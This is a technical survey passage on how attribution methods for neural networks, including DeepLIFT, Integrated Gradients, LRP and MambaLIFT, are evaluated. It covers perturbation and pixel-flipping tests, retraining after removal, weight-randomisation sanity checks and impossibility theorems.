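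Ancona and colleagues prove that the five methods they compare (gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion) can all correctly predict the effect of removing any $n$ inputs, for every $n$, only if the network is linear or behaves linearly on the task. If the scores are right for $n = 1$, each must equal the effect of removing that input alone. If they are also right for larger groups, the effect of removing a group must be the sum of those separate effects, so the inputs can't interact. A function without interactions can still be nonlinear in each input, as $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ is. Occlusion is right for every group of inputs to that function, but gradient times input gives $2x_i^2$, twice the true effect.

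Since no method can pass completely, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each one came. For each input and each $n$, they drew 100 random groups of $n$ features and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the true changes in output. They averaged this over a thousand inputs from each dataset, varying $n$ from 1 to about 80% of the features. The networks classified handwritten digits, small photographs, large photographs and film reviews.

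Occlusion was best at identifying the few most important inputs, but its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. For larger groups, Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. In one of their digit networks, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of a 0, and occlusion did not. When they removed pixels in order of score, the output changed faster with occlusion's ranking for about the first 20 pixels, and faster with Integrated Gradients' ranking after that. Removing one pixel from the empty middle hardly matters while its neighbours are intact, but removing many does.

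DeepLIFT closely matched Integrated Gradients except on the LSTM for film reviews, which multiplies activations. The version tested had no rule for products, so its failure there is not evidence against versions that have one. A shallow network for the same reviews behaved almost linearly, and on it all the methods agreed and predicted the effect of removing inputs almost perfectly at nearly every group size.

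The result on large photographs is the most worrying for practical use. All the gradient-based methods predicted the sign of an effect poorly on Inception V3, a deep image classifier, so a user could not rely on a positive score to mean that removing the pixel would lower the output. These experiments date from 2017 and include no transformers.

### Pixel flipping on VMamba

Kakati and Puhan provide a much more recent test. They replaced pixels with a uniform average colour, a tenth of the image at a time, and measured the area under the curve of the logit. Their score is the area when the least relevant pixels go first minus the area when the most relevant go first. They chose each method's settings on 1,000 images and then tested it on 1,000 others:

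| Method | VMamba-T | VMamba-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Integrated Gradients, average colour as reference | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad, gradients averaged over 30 noisy copies | 1.36 | 1.07 |
| Integrated Gradients, four noise images as references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| MambaLIFT, the same four references | 4.16 | 3.81 |

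Gradient times input did little better than chance on the smaller network, VMamba-T, and slightly worse on the larger one, VMamba-B. MambaLIFT did best on both, but it led MambaLRP by only 0.28 on VMamba-T and 0.09 on VMamba-B.

That lead depends on what replaces the pixels. Kakati and Puhan repeated the test with the same maps, replacing the pixels with those from a blurred copy of the image. The 95% confidence interval for the lead then ran from just above zero to 0.12 on VMamba-T, and from −0.03 to 0.09 on VMamba-B. By their own criteria, MambaLIFT was no worse than MambaLRP on VMamba-T and equivalent to it on VMamba-B. Its advantage over Integrated Gradients remained large.

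It would be a mistake to credit that advantage to DeepLIFT's finite differences. MambaLIFT also borrows its convolution rule from LRP. A parameter $\gamma$ sets the extra weight for contributions that agree in sign with the unit's change, and $\gamma = 0$ gives DeepLIFT's ordinary Linear rule. Kakati and Puhan's results on the first 1,000 images allow a comparison:

| Method on VMamba-T | Average colour as reference | Four noise references |
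|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.32 | 2.52 |
| MambaLIFT, $\gamma = 0$ | 2.05 | 2.79 |
| MambaLIFT, $\gamma = 0.15$ | 3.75 | 4.10 |

With the noise references, MambaLIFT under the Linear rule beats Integrated Gradients by only 0.27. The LRP rule adds another 1.31. MambaLRP gains even more from the LRP rule, rising from 1.89 without the extra weight to 3.85 at its best setting. With the average colour as its reference, MambaLIFT at $\gamma = 0.15$ scores slightly lower than MambaLRP, so MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP also depends on the noise references.

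Both methods predicted the effect of replacing pixels with the average colour better when the reference was noise than when it was the average colour itself. This is surprising, because in the second case the reference and the replacement are the same. Averaging over four references can't be the whole explanation, because Integrated Gradients also scored 2.11 with a single blurred image as its reference.

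Changing the reference also changes the map. As the section on gates mentioned, the maps for average colour and for black had a rank correlation of only 0.11. The correlation was no higher for a lightly blurred reference, and it was 0.39 for the average over four noise references. Each map explains a different comparison, so a low correlation doesn't by itself prove that any of them is wrong, but it does mean that which pixels appear to matter depends on the reference.

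Kakati and Puhan's pixel-flipping test also can't check the signs of the scores, which were the weak point on Inception V3. They ranked pixels by the absolute size of their scores, so a pixel with a score of −2 counts the same as one with a score of 2.

### Replacing a mechanism inside the network

MambaLIFT also divides the change in the logit among the mechanisms inside each block of VMamba. Kakati and Puhan compared these shares with real interventions. They reset one mechanism to its value on the reference, left the rest of the network alone, and recorded how far the logit fell. These are the rank correlations between the scores and the measured falls:

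| Mechanism reset in one block | Noise references | Average colour | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| New content entering the memory | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Whole scanning branch | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Content that bypasses the memory | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| All the factors that select content | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| The factor that reads out the memory | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.04 |
| Memory carried from earlier steps | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

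None of these relationships is strong enough for choosing which mechanism to change, and for the memory and the selection factors the relationship is slightly negative. A programming error is an unlikely cause, because scores and effects agreed to within 0.14% when Kakati and Puhan moved the reference very close to the actual image and used the Linear rule for convolutions. The disagreement appears only when the changes are large enough for the mechanisms to interact. The effect of resetting the whole scanning branch differed by 0.54 to 0.93 logits from the sum of the effects of resetting its parts.

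Blocking the memory in every block at once contradicted the scores even more clearly. With noise references, MambaLIFT attributes 30% of the rise in the logit to memory, which suggests that the logit would fall without it, but the logit increased by 29% of that rise. With the average colour as reference, the attributed share was 10% and the logit rose by 25%. The signs agreed only with the blurred reference, where the share was 56% and the logit fell by 15%.

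The interventions also put the network in an unusual state, with one mechanism behaving as if the input were noise and all the others as if it were a photograph. But anyone who edits a network's mechanisms will create such states, and MambaLIFT's scores predict the result poorly. The gradient-based estimates of patching in language models did far better in many cases, but they directly estimate the effect of a single patch.

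### Mutagenesis as the measurement in genomics

In-silico mutagenesis measures the effects of perturbations in DNA models. Its results can differ from DeepLIFT's even when both are correct, so comparing them takes some care.

Take a model that is just a weighted sum, with weight $w_b$ for letter $b$ at some position where the sequence has the letter $a$. If the reference contains the background frequencies $p_b$, DeepLIFT's score for the position is

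$$w_a - \sum_b p_b w_b = \sum_{b \neq a} p_b\,(w_a - w_b).$$

Each difference $w_a - w_b$ is the fall in output when $b$ replaces $a$, so DeepLIFT's score is a weighted sum of the three mutation effects. Mutagenesis usually reports their average, which weights each effect by one third. If all four letters are equally common, DeepLIFT weights each effect by one quarter, so its score is exactly three quarters of the mutagenesis score. It is smaller because the reference already gives $a$ a weight of one quarter. Averaging over many shuffled references has the same effect.

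Agreement in rank is therefore a fairer requirement than agreement in size. Where the network isn't linear, DeepLIFT's scores and the effects of perturbations also differ in more than size. When a sequence has two redundant binding sites, a researcher who uses mutagenesis as the benchmark would count DeepLIFT's scores for them as false alarms, while one looking for binding sites would count the same scores as correct.

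### Retraining after removal

ROAR avoids the problem of damaged inputs, but its results for methods related to DeepLIFT are discouraging. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to small colour photographs. With scores from DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation, the retrained networks kept their original accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Accuracy dropped much sooner with several other methods, including Grad-CAM, which scores coarse regions of an image.

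DeepSHAP's highest-scoring pixels may be unimportant, or the new networks may recover the lost information from the pixels that remain. The ROAR paper warns that if a set of inputs is completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *GANMEX* (2020) adds that ROAR measures a series of new networks, so its results reveal more about the key features of the dataset than about the network being explained. Suppose a dataset has two identical columns and the original network uses only the first. A correct attribution gives all the credit to the first column, but once that column is removed, the new network learns to use the second, and the correct attribution fails the test.

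Smooth maps also seem to score better under ROAR. The 2021 experiment tested whether this explained Grad-CAM's good results by smoothing another method's maps, and that method then performed about as well. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in both ROAR and a related test called ROAD. Scores from DeepLIFT and from gradients tend to vary sharply between neighbouring pixels, so the pixels removed are scattered and most of the area around them stays in place, whereas removing a smooth region takes out a whole part of an object, such as an ear or a wheel.

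### Randomising the weights

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, ran the weight-randomisation test on many backpropagation methods with modified rules. They used 200 images and tested the methods on a small network and two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. DeepLIFT was the only method with clearly modified rules to pass. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution and the versions of LRP that favour positive contributions barely changed when the later layers received random weights.

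The failing methods also gave almost identical maps for the correct class and for a random one. In one example, LRP's positive-only rule gave practically the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". For the methods that passed, the similarity between the two maps was between 0.4 and 0.8, where 1 means identical.

Each step back through a layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix. If a rule passes on only positive contributions, the matrix has no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix maps every vector onto the same line, so in that limit the last layer can change only the map's overall scale or sign.

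A layer of two units shows this. Suppose each unit sends 0.6 of its relevance to the unit directly below and 0.4 to the other:

| Layers passed | All relevance starts on unit 1 | All relevance starts on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.5002, 0.4998 | 0.4998, 0.5002 |

After five layers, the starting point hardly matters. But if the shares were 1.2 and −0.2, which also add up to 1, the results would be 3.19 and −2.19 in the first case and −2.19 and 3.19 in the second. Negative shares magnify the difference between the two starting points.

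DeepLIFT uses the signed weights, so positive and negative relevance mix as the signal goes back. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. A common version of LRP that subtracts negative contributions still converged, so including some negative values does not always prevent convergence. Combining different versions of LRP across layers helped only partly on VGG-16. The later layers could then change how strongly each region lit up, but not which details stood out within it.

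*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that maps from DeepLIFT and DeepLIFT SHAP change when the weights do. However, even a method that assigned scores at random would pass this test, because its map would be different every time.

Failing the check may not be conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) ran it on specially built tasks. In one, each image contains both a digit and a shape, and one network is trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this version. Most standard image sets have one object per image, so even a network with random weights may produce a map that outlines it. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that maps from modified backpropagation rules show the input information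 used in a decision and shouldn't be read as scores for the inputs.

The pixel-flipping results conflict somewhat with this test over which rule to choose. The convolution rule that improved MambaLIFT's pixel-flipping score so much is a mild form of the rules that fail this test. As $\gamma$ grows, a unit whose output rose passes relevance back only to the inputs that raised it, although at $\gamma = 0.15$ the negative contributions remain.

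### What a complete score cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in the model's output from the reference. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

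Suppose a user wants to know whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the output. These three functions of one input all go from 0 at the reference, $x = 0$, to 1 at the actual input, $x = 2$:

| Function | Score of $x$ | Change in output when $x$ rises to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | 1 | 0.05 |
| $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $2x - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ | 1 | −0.1 |

Any complete method must give $x$ a score of 1 in all three cases, so a user can't tell from the score whether the function is rising, flat or falling. The theorem extends this to any pair of local behaviours the user might want to tell apart, provided the class of models includes simple piecewise linear functions, as the class of moderately sized ReLU networks does.

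Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as a bound on hypothesis tests. Let sensitivity be the probability of detecting some behaviour when it is present, and specificity the probability of correctly reporting its absence, each for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A rule that detects the behaviour with a probability of at least 0.8 can guarantee a probability of no more than 0.2 of correctly finding it absent in models without it. Flipping a biased coin without looking at the scores does equally well. The gradient, however, always gives the right answer for a small enough change.

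This result describes the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider averages. For the functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable reference distribution, the score has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of the functions. They also trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets and tested whether each method could predict if small changes in an input would raise the output, and if they would affect it much. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

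DeepLIFT is not strictly covered by the theorem, because it can violate linearity. Sundararajan and colleagues built two equivalent networks, $f$ and $g$. A third network that computes $g - f$ outputs zero for every input, yet DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5 at (3, 1). This exemption does little to defend DeepLIFT, because the three functions in the table involve only one input. Completeness alone therefore determines the score, and DeepLIFT gives $x$ a score of 1 for each function.

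Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the reference lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, so their theorem concerns small changes near the actual input. It doesn't show that reference-based scores fail to predict the effect of returning to the reference. Setting $x$ back to 0 lowers all three outputs by exactly 1, as the score predicts. With several inputs, the scores do often fail to predict this effect, but the cause is interactions between the inputs.

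*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) goes further than Bilodeau and colleagues. It argues that scores for single inputs fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and it proposes scoring groups instead. It also says the earlier paper offers no clear way forward, which is a little harsh, since Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model many times on the changes in question. Sarpong and Commey describe the theorem as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That isn't quite what it proves, since SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both of its conditions, and the problem is that a user can infer little from their scores.

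### Whether perturbation is a fair judge

Most of these tests treat the effect of a perturbation as the truth and the score as an estimate of it. That is reasonable when the user cares about the perturbation itself, such as a genetic variant or a higher income on a loan application. If a one-pass score disagrees with the measured effect, the score is wrong for that purpose, and running the model on the changed input is better.

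For a photograph there is usually no such change, so the person running the test has to choose a replacement for the pixels. The choice between a uniform average colour and blurring, with a tenth of the pixels changed, was enough to remove most of MambaLIFT's lead. The replacement acts as a second reference, and a method can do well because its scores suit it. Using several replacements at least shows which results depend on the choice. The large gap between MambaLIFT and gradient times input is unlikely to be due to the colour chosen, but the lead of 0.09 over MambaLRP might be.

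Perturbing one input at a time favours occlusion, which measures the effect of exactly that change, while removing all the inputs at once favours methods whose scores add up to the right total. A comparison should therefore report results for more than one group size. Random groups are also a limited test because they rarely contain exactly the pixels of an object, which is the group a person would most naturally ask about.

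Some researchers test attribution scores without perturbation, by checking whether the scores are useful. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, computed scores for two translation models and fed them into the attention of a smaller, untrained student model. If the scores capture how the larger model connects source words to translated words, they should help the student. They tested translation from German, French and Arabic into English. Attention weights, a perturbation method called Value Zeroing, and gradient times activation at an inner layer helped most. DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input helped less, and less consistently.

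This test is also biased. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce each method's scores, and the scores it reproduced most accurately also helped the student most. Attention weights were the easiest to reproduce. The student may therefore benefit from scores that resemble what a transformer would compute anyway, whether or not they predict what the larger model does when a word is missing.
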